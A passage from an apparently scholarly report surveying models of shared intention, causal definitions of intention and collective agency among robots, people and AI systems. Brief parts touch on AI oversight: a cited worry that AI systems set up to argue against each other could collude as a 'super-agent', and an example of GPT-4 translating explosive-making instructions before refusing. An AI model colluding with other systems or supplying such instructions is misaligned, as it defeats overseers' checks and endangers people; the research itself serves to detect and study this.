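- REPLACE fixes the policies of some agents and makes them part of the environment.
- BR (best response) finds the best policy for the one agent left.
- JP (joint planning) finds the best plan for a set of agents, as if one agent controlled them all and wanted to maximise their total reward.

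The observer can combine these operations to model complicated relationships. To model A's response to an alliance between B and C, the observer finds B and C's best joint plan against a naive version of A, then treats that plan as part of the environment and finds A's best reply. To model a betrayal by C, the observer assumes that A and B are following a plan for all three and finds C's best reply. Each structure predicts different movements, and the observer updates its beliefs about the structure by the same rule it used for goals.

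The number of possible structures grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents can form teams in 5 ways, four in 15 and ten in 115,975, and differences in how sophisticated each agent is add more possibilities. Shum and colleagues suggest limiting the levels of sophistication or sampling the possibilities.

In two experiments, people and the algorithm saw the same scenes and were asked to make the same inferences and predictions. The first used nine scenes in which hunters moved for three time steps. The algorithm identified the relationships after a few observations, and its pattern of judgments closely matched people's. This match is good evidence about how people judge who is on whose side, but people can be wrong, and a model that matches them would repeat their mistakes.

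### The Imagined We

Kleiman-Weiner and Shum's models test *whether* agents are cooperating. Another group of models assumes that they are and asks what the team wants. The best-known is the Imagined We, in which each agent reasons about a single mind that directs all the cooperators like limbs. Stacy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation*, describe this mind by its joint beliefs (B), joint desires (D) and joint intentions (I). The probability of any particular joint mind is

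P(B, D, I) = P(B) × P(D) × P(I | B, D)

What "we" intend depends on what "we" believe and want, as if the group had a single mind. This joint mind contains only public information, which everyone knows that everyone has. Each agent has its own version of this imagined mind, so the agents coordinate well only if their versions agree.

Separate agents can reach agreement by repeating four steps:

1. Each agent considers the goals "we" might have and works out what a single mind in control of everyone would do to reach each one.
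2. It observes how the team members move and raises the probability of the goals that best explain their movements.
3. It picks a goal, favouring the more probable ones, and does its own part of the plan for that goal.
4. The others observe this and update in turn.

In an invented example, two hunters can chase prey X or prey Y, which are equally easy to catch. Each hunter expects a team member to step towards the prey "we" want with probability 0.7 and towards the other with probability 0.3. At first they have no evidence of what "we" want and step in different directions, which leaves the odds even. Next, both happen to step towards X, and the probability that "we" want X rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Both hunters are now more likely to chase X, and if both step towards it again, the probability rises to about 0.97.

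The two hunters had no shared goal at first. Each took an accident as evidence of a goal they shared, and because both did, they came to share it. An outside investigator who drew the same inference from their first few steps would date the shared intention too early.

Tang, Stacy and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, tested this process in a simulated real-time hunt. Their agents converged on a joint intention from random beginnings, even with noisy observations and uncertain models. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting*, had people play a hunting game and found that they cooperated robustly even with many possible targets.

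A later study, *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, compared human teams, Imagined We teams and teams of agents that had learned by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The human and Imagined We teams kept to one animal and caught it, regardless of how many animals there were or how fast they ran. The reward-sharing teams could not sustain this. In one recorded hunt with four animals, their three hunters each chased a different one and caught nothing. This is the Hi-Lo problem again, since a common reward doesn't determine which animal to choose. The result doesn't rule out a different learning algorithm finding a way to choose.

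"Joint commitment" in these studies means that a team keeps chasing the same animal. This is a much weaker sense of commitment than Levesque and colleagues or Gilbert use. Under it, a hunter who gives up has no duty to tell the others, and they have no special standing to complain.

The Imagined We also differs from Bratman's account. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, contrasts interconnected planning, in which people's plans concern each other's plans, with parallel planning, in which each person plans everyone's actions. An agent with an Imagined We does something close to parallel planning, so it doesn't have to represent beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. But like someone with one of Searle's we-intentions, it can imagine a "we" that nobody else has in mind.

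### Signals and instructions

Movements reveal an intention slowly, and team members often know things that the others don't. Stacy and colleagues therefore add signals to the model. Two agents look for a target item on a grid, but only the signaller knows which item it is. The signaller can walk to the item, give up, or name one feature, such as "red" or "circle". Each step deducts 1 point, signals deduct none, and both agents receive 8 points if either reaches the target.

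The receiver interprets the signal by considering what would make sense for the pair. Suppose the signaller says "red" when one red item is next to the signaller and another is next to the receiver. If the target were the item next to the signaller, the signaller would have walked to it, so "red" must mean the item next to the receiver. An agent that considers only the words can't draw this conclusion.

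The table shows how well different models performed with nine items when every signal fit at least two of them. The figures cover trials where communicating was the best policy, and are percentages of what a planner with full information and control of both agents would earn.

| Model | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|
| Imagined We | 71.5% |
| Joint costs and rewards, without reasoning about word choice | 19.4% |
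| Reasoning about word choice, without joint costs and rewards | 3.7% |

The agents didn't need to reason many levels deep about each other. With six items, the simplest Imagined We pair reached 78% of the best possible score in one layout and 64% in another, while the most sophisticated pair that reasoned only about word choice reached 50% and 45%. The worst pairs combined a sophisticated signaller with a very literal receiver, presumably because the signaller relied on inferences that the receiver never made. These results are from simulations, and Stacy and colleagues leave the comparison with human behaviour to future work.

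Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, apply the idea to an outside observer. A human and a robot move through a maze of locked doors so that the human can pick up one of four gems. At the start, the human may give an instruction, such as asking for the blue key. If π_g is the team's joint plan for gem g, u is the instruction, and a₁ and a₂ are the human's and the robot's actions, then

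P(g | u, actions) ∝ P(g) × P(u | π_g) × Π P(a₁ | π_g) P(a₂ | π_g)

The product runs over all the time steps so far. A language model, GPT-3 Curie, estimates how likely the instruction is given the plan. If the human asks the robot to unlock the blue door, a gem that the human could reach alone becomes an unlikely goal, and so does one behind the red door.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instructions. The correlation between the model's probabilities and people's average judgments was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. The team had fitted the model's one adjustable setting, the amount of noise in the agents' choices, to those judgments, but the correlations stayed high over a wide range of values.

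The table shows the average probability the model assigned to the team's true goal. Chance is 0.25, since there are four gems to choose from. The model started at that level when it saw only actions, but well above it when there was an instruction.

| Observer | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, actions only | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
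| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, actions only | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

An instruction was thus more informative than the first half of the actions, but by the end the actions alone were nearly as good. The method has trouble with inefficient teams because it is based on the assumption that teams act almost optimally. Ying and colleagues found that it could go wrong if the human merely stood still for a few extra steps.

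It is also odd to model a team as one mind and then have one member instruct the other. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the model as a practical approximation, which saves the observer from tracking each agent's beliefs about the goal. A more serious limit for this report is that every episode showed a real team, so the model never had to decide whether the two agents were cooperating at all.

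### Coordinating without a joint mind

Agents can also coordinate well by inferring each other's individual intentions. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020), in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, built agents for a cooking game in which players chop onions, cook them and serve soup. Each agent infers which subtask its partner intends to do. If both intend to do the same one and the partner is closer, the agent switches to another.

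In an experiment with 111 people, partners of this kind scored about 122 points more with a human than partners that planned just as well but ignored the human's intentions. The gain is modest, less than the 150 points earned by serving one dish the moment someone orders it. Pairs of humans did best. *Too many cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses inverse planning for a similar kitchen problem, in which cooks sometimes have to work together on one task and sometimes have to divide the work.

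Maisto and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive inference*, simulated two agents who had to press the same coloured button. When neither agent had a strong preference, they worked out a joint goal by watching each other move. When one had a strong preference, the other followed. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, object that this model assumes both that the agents have the same goal and that an agent's location directly reveals its goal. Their own agent keeps its beliefs separate from what it thinks its partner believes.

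Pitliya and colleagues simulated two agents that have to swap corners on a three-by-three grid. If both take the shortest path, they collide in the centre and get stuck. An agent that models its partner's beliefs predicts the collision and goes around the centre. In a second simulation, it leaves a known apple to its partner and looks for another. The agent's only goal is to reach its own corner or eat an apple, although Pitliya and colleagues call its behaviour cooperation. It is more like the stranger on Fifth Avenue, who avoids bumping into the two friends without joining their walk.

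Recent work has made these inferences faster and applied them to harder settings. *RecBayes* (2025) identifies a team and its task without seeing the teammates' actions or the full state, in environments with up to nearly a million states, but it can recognise only teams and tasks from a known set. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) keeps a running estimate of which skill a teammate is using, such as fetching or delivering something, and a language model uses the estimate to revise its plan.

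*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) covers agents that respond to each other, in this case a robot and an opponent meeting at an intersection. The robot was safer when it considered the range of goals the opponent might have than when it used a single best guess. Investigators could likewise consider the range of intentions a team might have, since a single best guess doesn't show how likely the alternatives were.

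### When several intentions fit

The same behaviour can fit several intentions, which is the main objection to inferring intentions from behaviour. More data helps only if those intentions would lead to different behaviour.

Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that two robots agreed on which side of the crate to push and that each has a fixed factory setting, chosen independently. The robots are certain to push the same side if they agreed, and have a 0.5 probability of doing so if they did not. Seeing them push the same side once therefore raises the probability of an agreement to 2/3. It is still 2/3 after a year of matching pushes, because once the first push has matched, both hypotheses predict that every later one will too.

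Robots that change sides from day to day would provide much better evidence. If they match for ten days, the odds against independent random choices go up by a factor of 1,024, but this would only rule out coincidence. Both robots might be following a signal, such as a coin toss they can see, without having agreed on anything.

A missing hypothesis can also make weak evidence look strong. In the doorway example, two waits raised the probability of a joint plan to 0.97. A third possibility is that the robot's safety rules make it let others through, which would also give waiting a probability of 0.6. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of a joint plan after two waits is only 0.49, and no number of further waits will raise it above 0.5.

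Models that assume a team are especially likely to infer a shared intention where there is none. An observer who applied the Imagined We to the people running through Searle's park would be very confident that they jointly want to reach the shelter. The clustering method in *Intention Recognition for Multiple Agents* has a related weakness, since it groups agents by the landmarks they seem to be heading for.

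Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, make a weaker assumption. They infer a reward function for each team member, and assume that members adapt to the goals they attribute to each other rather than knowing those goals beforehand. This is more realistic for new teams, but it still assumes that the members are collaborating.

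### Changing the partner's situation

An investigator who can intervene, or who has a good enough simulator, can elicit informative behaviour instead of waiting for it. The crosswalk study used counterfactual scenarios that changed the road and the pedestrian to reveal one driver's aim. To test for a shared intention, the investigator can change what happens to the *partner* and see how the agent responds. The tests below are hypothetical examples based on the accounts of Bratman and of Levesque and colleagues.

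| Change | Response that suggests a shared intention | Another explanation | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 2's wheel jams on the way to the crate | Robot 1 frees it | Robot 1 helps everyone | Jam a stranger's wheel |
| Robot 1 alone finds that the crate can't move | It tells Robot 2 before leaving | Robot 1 broadcasts every fault | See whether uninvolved robots get the message |
| Robot 2 can no longer reach side A and heads for B | Robot 1 moves to B | Robot 1 wants the crate moved and predicts Robot 2 well | Give Robot 1 another way to move the crate |

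These tests can help distinguish an agreement from a factory setting, which a year of matching pushes could not do. Suppose Robot 1 would follow its partner to side B with probability 0.8 if the two robots had an agreement, but with probability 0.05 if Robot 1 had only a factory setting. If Robot 1 moves to B, the probability of an agreement rises from 2/3 to about 0.97. If Robot 1 stays at A, it falls to about 0.30.

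The comparisons matter as much as the tests. If Robot 1 frees its partner's wheel 80% of the time and a stranger's 75% of the time, its helpfulness is very weak evidence about the partnership. Pitliya and colleagues' agent would probably pass the third test in some form, since it adjusts to a partner's movements for its own reasons. A robot that wants the crate moved and knows it needs someone on the same side would probably pass too.

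The investigator could distinguish that robot from a real teammate by offering Robot 1 a machine that pushes as well as Robot 2. A robot with only a parallel intention no longer needs Robot 2 and can leave it waiting. A teammate might accept the machine too, but it should first agree on the change with Robot 2, or at least tell it. The test works best if Robot 2 can't interfere with the new arrangement, because otherwise Robot 1 has a selfish reason to keep Robot 2 informed.

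The mixed teams in the hunting study come close to an experiment of this kind. Human teams did about as well when Imagined We hunters replaced some of the people, but performance and the quality of the experience both fell as reward-sharing hunters replaced more of them. In one recorded hunt, two people chased the same animal while a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different one. Eventually one of the people gave up on their common target, and all three ended up chasing different animals. On Bratman's account, each person's intention persists only as long as the other participants' intentions do, so a cooperative hunter might give up on an unresponsive team. But an investigator who saw only the end of the hunt might conclude that the person had never meant to cooperate.

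The tests can also give conflicting results, because they measure different things. Marta and José agreed to walk to the bank, but each secretly plans to cut the walk short. If Marta twists her ankle, José may welcome the excuse and do nothing to get them there, which counts against a shared intention on Bratman's account. If he then apologises for leaving, Gilbert would take the apology as a sign of a real commitment between them. Combining the two results into one score would hide the most useful finding, that José is bound by the agreement but doesn't intend to keep it.

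## Causal definitions of intention and groups that act as one agent

Changing a partner's situation can reveal whether an agent is cooperating, and a different change can reveal why the agent acts. Suppose an outcome were certain whatever the agent did. If the agent would then have no reason left to do what it did, it must have been acting to bring that outcome about. Causal definitions of intention make this test precise for a single agent. Researchers can extend it to groups by applying it to each member or by treating the whole group as one agent.

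### Intended outcomes and side effects

In an example from Ward and colleagues' *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To add some numbers, suppose Bob values the payment at 10 and the garage at 3.

| Certain to happen anyway | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
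| Bob gets the payment | 7 | 10 |
| Alice loses her car | 7 | 0 |

Bob intends to get the payment, because if it were certain anyway, he would do better to leave the garage alone. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the loss of the car were certain anyway.

The intention-quotient can't make this distinction. If Bob's only choice is whether to start the fire, he scores 1 both for getting the payment and for destroying the car. The causal definition separates the two outcomes, but it requires information about Bob's preferences that the quotient doesn't require.

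Ward and colleagues build on an earlier version by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. A model of this kind consists of variables and of equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. The agent has probabilities for how the situation might be, and a utility for each way it might turn out. An agent that does *a* intends to affect the variables O if they belong to a set O′ for which

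- some alternative action would be at least as good as *a* if every variable in O′ were certain to take the value that *a* would give it, and
- no smaller set within O′ has this property.

The larger set O′ allows for people with more than one reason for acting. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He values each death at 50 and going to prison at −200, so if the risk of prison is 10%, planting the bomb is worth 80 to him. If just one of the two were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 50, and Louis would still plant the bomb. If both were certain to die, doing nothing would be worth 100, and he would not plant it. He therefore intends to affect both. The second condition keeps side effects out of the set.

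This identifies the variables an agent is trying to affect, but not the values it wants them to take. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient is trying to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends the best value it considers possible.

Ward and colleagues object to this addition with the example of an algorithm that recommends videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm. Under the older definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, which it can't influence, but doesn't intend the ordinary watching that its choices cause.

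Their own definition makes outcomes certain only in particular settings, where a setting is one way that all the chance factors could turn out. An agent with policy π intends the outcomes of the variables Y in the settings W if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_(Y,W)]

and no smaller choice of Y or W would do. The left side is the utility that the agent expects from π. The right side is the utility it would expect from π̂ if, in the settings W, the variables Y were certain to take the values that π would give them. The settings where the user falls asleep drop out, because the algorithm makes no difference there. In general, an agent can't intend an outcome that it believes it can't affect.

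An investigator can check part of this with a diagram that has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to the agent's utility. For Bob, a chain runs from the fire through the payment to his utility. An arrow also runs from the fire to the car, but no arrows lead from the car to his utility. A chain shows only that the agent would intend the outcome under some equations and probabilities for the diagram's variables, not that the agent does intend it.

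Whether an outcome counts as intended also depends on which variables the investigator chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one person and stop. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the person's death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If one variable covers both, they intend the death too. The result also depends on which alternative the action is compared with. For example, someone might choose between two jobs with the same pay and take one to impress a girlfriend. If the comparison is with the other job, they intend only to impress her. If it is with not working, they also intend to earn the money.

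To apply the behavioural version of the definition, an investigator makes the outcome certain in the real environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. This doesn't require knowing what the agent wants or believes. Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. With the coin placed directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent that had trained with coins in many places did change course, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

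The test is less reliable when making an outcome certain also gives the agent new information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the remark changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm.

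### When the outcome depends on another agent

Ward and colleagues limit their definition to a single decision and leave several decisions to future work. The causal game, described by Hammond, Fox and colleagues in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), is a suitable model for that extension. It is a diagram like Bob's, but with decisions and utilities for several agents. For two robots pushing a crate, arrows lead from both pushes to the crate, and from the crate to each robot's utility.

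In a "mechanised" causal game, every variable has a second node for the rule that determines it. For a decision, this rule is the agent's policy. An arrow from Robot 1's policy to Robot 2's means that Robot 2 would choose a different policy if Robot 1 did. Such arrows can run in both directions. A solution is a combination of policies in which each is a rational response to the others, such as a Nash equilibrium.

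The simplest way to find out what Robot 1 intends is to hold Robot 2's policy fixed. Robot 2's push then becomes an ordinary chance variable, and the single-agent definition applies. The same test works for Robot 2. But if pushing takes effort and each robot wants the crate to move, the test gives the same results for two robots with matching factory settings as for two that had agreed to push, so testing each agent in turn can show at most that their intentions are parallel.

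If three robots push a crate when two are enough, the test may not even find that any one of them intentionally causes it to move, because the crate moves whatever any one of them does. The single-agent quotient also fails in this case.

The definition is more informative when one agent's choice affects what the other does. In an invented example, either robot can move the crate alone. Robot 2 has a weak battery, so it watches and pushes only if Robot 1 doesn't. Robot 1's utility rises by 1 if the crate moves and falls by 0.1 if Robot 1 pushes. It falls by 0.2 if Robot 2 pushes, because Robot 1 also values its partner's battery charge.

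| Certain to happen anyway | Value to Robot 1 of pushing | Value of standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| The crate moves | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Robot 2 rests | 0.9 | 0 |
| The crate moves and Robot 2 rests | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row is the only one where standing still is as good as pushing, so Robot 1 intends both to move the crate and to spare its partner. An investigator who modelled Robot 2 as always resting would have found only the intention to move the crate.

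Robot 1 can have an intention about Robot 2 here because Robot 2 watches before acting. If they chose simultaneously, there would be no causal path from Robot 1's decision to Robot 2's, and Robot 1 couldn't intend anything about what Robot 2 does. That makes it hard to express Bratman's requirement that each person intend that the other's intention play a part. An earlier message from Robot 1 would supply the missing path, but so would a lie that tricked Robot 2 into pushing, so the diagram doesn't distinguish cooperation from deception.

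### Treating the group as the agent

When Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss who is to blame for overfishing, they briefly consider treating all the fishermen as a single agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, work out when treating a group as a single agent is justified. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has.

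Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent if a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts what the group does and how interventions would change it. In the main version, an agent is rational if its policy is always a best response to the circumstances, according to some utility function. By this definition, anything is an agent if its utility is constant, since every policy is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

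To compare the two models, the investigator needs two translations. One, τ, turns the values of the detailed variables V into values of the simple variables V*. The other, ω, turns interventions in the detailed model into interventions in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y))

In other words, intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result gives the same answer as simplifying the intervention first and applying it to the simple model.

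The first example is an actor-critic system, a common design for software that learns from rewards. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and its only objective is accuracy. The actor's only objective is to get a high prediction. The actor can press a left or a right button. The left button turns on a green light with probability 0.2 and the right button with probability 0.7; otherwise, a red light comes on. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 if the light is green and 0.1 if it is red.

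An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for the left button and 0.66 for the right, so the actor presses the right one. If someone swaps the rewards for the two colours, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to the left. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

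Under Ward and colleagues' condition, neither the actor nor the critic can intend to affect the light. The actor's utility depends on its action and the critic's prediction, and no chain of arrows leads through the light to that utility. The critic's utility does depend on the light, since the light affects the reward, but no arrow leads from the critic's decision to the light. In the one-agent model, a chain leads from the button through the light to the reward, so the system as a whole can intend to affect the light even though neither member can.

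However, the one-agent model doesn't include the critic, and the translation ω doesn't cover interventions on the critic. If someone froze the critic's predictions and then swapped the rewards, the actor would keep pressing the right button, while an agent that wanted the reward would switch. So whether a group counts as an agent depends partly on which interventions the investigator cares about.

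Two agents with a common goal cannot always be modelled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with the structure of Hi-Lo, where two agents who each make a best response to the other can both settle on the better option or both on the worse one. A single agent in control of both choices would always take the better one. The one-agent model therefore excludes an outcome that the pair could reach, so it is not a valid abstraction.

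It becomes valid if each agent reasons as a "first mover", choosing on the assumption that the other will then make a best response. Both agents then pick the better option, as they would with team reasoning. But a first mover still asks "what should I do?" and needs accurate beliefs about what the partner wants. If the two options were equally good, agents who reasoned this way could pick different ones.

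Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. The proposition concerns abstractions in which every intervention in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model. It has two further conditions:

- The members' policies never change in response to anything else in the model.
- The simple model preserves every distinction between the inputs to the group's decision.

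Two robots that push side A because of a factory setting meet the first condition, so they can't form a non-trivial agent in any abstraction that also meets the other conditions.

The condition on inputs prevents a group from seeming to adapt when it has not. Suppose a group always turns left at a red sign and right at a blue one, but the simple model records only that there was a sign. If blue signs become more common, the group will turn right more often, and it will seem to have changed its policy even though only the mix of signs has changed.

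Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could provide assurance that AI systems set up to argue against each other are not pursuing a common goal. This proposition is a modest start, because a fixed policy can be very sophisticated. A team of robots might have programs that deal sensibly with every contingency, but since the programs never change, the team would not count as a non-trivial agent unless the model also included the process that produced those programs.

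### Countries as agents

Few groups will match a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely some groups approach it. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on its level of pollution, q, and the citizens' utilities depend on this level and on the world total, Q. The one-agent model gives each country the utility

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

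where A, B and D are numbers that describe the country's preferences. The citizens' own utilities have the same form.

The interventions reduce citizens' preference for pollution by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. A neural network learns to translate each intervention into a new ratio A/B for every country, and the one-agent model then predicts the pollution levels. Jørgensen and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 interventions and tested it on 500 others. Their baseline always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention.

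They tried three voting rules. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Median voting chooses the middle vote. Random dictator lets one randomly chosen citizen decide for each country. The errors in the table are averaged over the tests and summed across the five countries.

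| Voting rule | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The VCG result is mostly a check on the method. The sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as the individual utilities, so the one-agent model is exactly right under VCG, and the remaining error comes from estimation. The median voting result is more interesting because the one-agent model isn't guaranteed to be right under that rule.

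But the study is a weak test of whether the countries act like agents. When every country makes a best response, the one-agent model predicts that each will choose

q = ½(A/B) − (D/B)Q

The network can output a new ratio A/B for each country after every intervention, based on the preferences of all 1,000 citizens. For any five pollution levels, some set of five ratios produces exactly those levels, so a voting rule with bizarre but predictable results could fit the model as well as a sensible one. A stricter test would let each country's ratio depend only on its own citizens.

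The failure under random dictator doesn't show that an agent is missing, either. Once the draw picks a citizen, the country does exactly what that one rational person wants. The network can't predict the result because its input doesn't include the draw's outcome.

### Group minds and the vote on the train

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that some groups have minds of their own, because they can reach conclusions that none of their members accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with three colleagues deciding whether to take the train from an airport. They agree that they should take it if and only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough.

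| | Safe enough? | Quick enough? | Scenic enough? | Take the train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on the conclusion, they unanimously reject the train, which is hard to reconcile with their majority judgments that it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. If they instead let those three judgments settle the question, they take a train that none of them thinks they should take.

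Pettit assumes that rational integration is a sign of a mind. In this case, the group's conclusion follows from its own earlier judgments and contradicts what every member thinks, so one can't dismiss the idea of a group mind by saying that the group's judgments merely summarise those of its members.

The Encyclopedia raises the objection that the colleagues may follow this procedure only because each of them intends the group to be consistent. Those intentions would then explain the group's decision without any need for a group mind. The objection assumes that the consistency comes from the members' intentions, which the Encyclopedia acknowledges can be disputed. For example, a written constitution might impose the procedure on members who have no interest in consistency.

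This objection doesn't undermine Jørgensen and colleagues' notion, because they begin with a complete model of the members. On their view, an explanation in terms of the members and a one-agent model can both be correct. Here, the one-agent model would represent the group as a traveller who believes whatever the majority believes about the train. If A came to doubt that the train was safe, the majority view on safety would change, and the model would correctly predict that the group stays off the train. If the members instead voted on the conclusion, the same model would wrongly predict from their original judgments that they take the train.

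Some philosophers think a mind requires more than predictable behaviour. Hans Bernhard Schmid, whom the Encyclopedia cites, argues that each member of a group mind must have a distinctive awareness of the group as "us". The actor and the critic presumably lack this awareness.

### Markets and walkers

A group agent doesn't need a shared intention. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market as a possible group agent whose members have different aims, although they don't model one. In an invented example, four people would each sell a bicycle, for at least 2, 4, 6 and 8, and four others would each buy one, for up to 9, 7, 5 and 3. At a price of 5.5, two bicycles are sold. A single agent that wanted the largest total gain would arrange the same two sales, since a third would move a bicycle from someone who values it at 6 to someone who values it at 5. If the sellers' minimum prices all fall by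 2, the market settles on three sales at about 4.5, and the single agent would also arrange those three sales.

The one-agent model thus predicts how this market responds to a change, but nobody in it is trying to maximise the total gain. If that total were certain, each buyer and seller would still want to make their own deal, so none of them intends it. (Real markets often fit the model less well, for instance when one seller is big enough to set the price.)

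People can even know about a group agent's aim and contribute to it without sharing it. The Encyclopedia describes a graduate student in physics whose funding exists because the United States wants to beat the Soviet Union in the space race. The student works on rockets and cares about a career and a mortgage, but not at all about the race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it without being committed to what it is doing.

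People can also share an intention without forming a group agent. Suppose two friends go for a walk every Sunday, and each would wait for the other or change plans to stay together. Both prefer the river path to the road, but they have never discussed it. They have always taken the road, each because they expect the other to. These friends can meet all of Bratman's conditions for a shared intention to go for a walk. But a single agent with their common preferences would take the river path, so the one-agent model predicts the wrong route.

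Gilbert might reply that the friends have committed to walking "as a body", which already makes them something like one agent. But a commitment to act like one person doesn't guarantee that they will choose as well as one person would. If they talked about the route, they would probably switch to the river, and the one-agent model would fit them better, even though they would not share the intention to walk together any more than before.

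An investigator therefore needs different interventions to detect a group that acts as one agent and to detect a shared intention. Changing the sellers' minimum prices, or closing the road, tests whether a group adjusts as one rational agent would. To test for a shared intention, the investigator can put one member in difficulty, as with the robot whose wheel jammed. If one of the friends twists an ankle, the other stops walking and helps, but if the buyer who would pay 9 falls ill, trading continues and the second bicycle goes to the buyer who would pay 5.

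## Responsibility for what a group brings about

An investigator may establish that several agents shared an intention, or that they behaved as one agent, and still not know which of them should answer for the harm they caused. Cano Córdoba and colleagues mention two such problems but leave them open. The first is the problem of many hands, where it is hard to assign responsibility because many agents contributed to an outcome. The second is the responsibility void, where a group should answer for an outcome although no member is individually responsible for it.

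### Many hands

Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in modern government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thinks the usual responses, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the group as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He prefers to ask what each official caused, whether they did it voluntarily, and which excuses reduce their responsibility.

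Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, make this approach more exact. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if

- the person's conduct came from an autonomous choice,
- it was a causal factor in the outcome, and
- the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The second condition uses a test of causation that works even when no single agent made the difference. An action is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. When three robots push a crate and two are enough to move it, any two form a sufficient set, and both are necessary to that set. Each robot is therefore a cause, although each has a scope of agency of 0.

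The third condition for responsibility is that the agent had another reasonable option with a smaller chance of contributing to the outcome. A robot that stands still can't contribute to moving the crate, so if the robots are autonomous enough to be responsible for anything, all three are responsible for moving it. The involvement of many agents therefore doesn't by itself create a responsibility void, in which no one is responsible for the outcome.

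People can meet these three conditions without intending the outcome, or even while opposing it. *Voids or Fragmentation*, by Braham and van Hees, discusses the 2000 US presidential election, in which George W. Bush narrowly won Florida and New Hampshire. People there who voted for Ralph Nader could have lowered their chance of contributing to Bush's victory by voting for Al Gore. They therefore meet the conditions and are partly responsible for his victory, although most of them disagreed strongly with him.

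Cano Córdoba and colleagues instead describe a void as a case where no individual *intended* the outcome, which makes voids much more common. If two reckless drivers collide and injure someone, neither intended the injury, but both could easily be responsible in Braham and van Hees's sense.

### When a void can arise

The best-known argument for responsibility voids is Pettit's. It has the same structure as the vote in which three colleagues take a train that none of them thinks they should take. Each can point out that they opposed the final decision. Braham and van Hees reply that each colleague could have made that decision less likely by voting "no" on safety, speed and scenery, whatever they thought of each. If voting this way was a reasonable option, everyone who did not take it is responsible, so there is no void.

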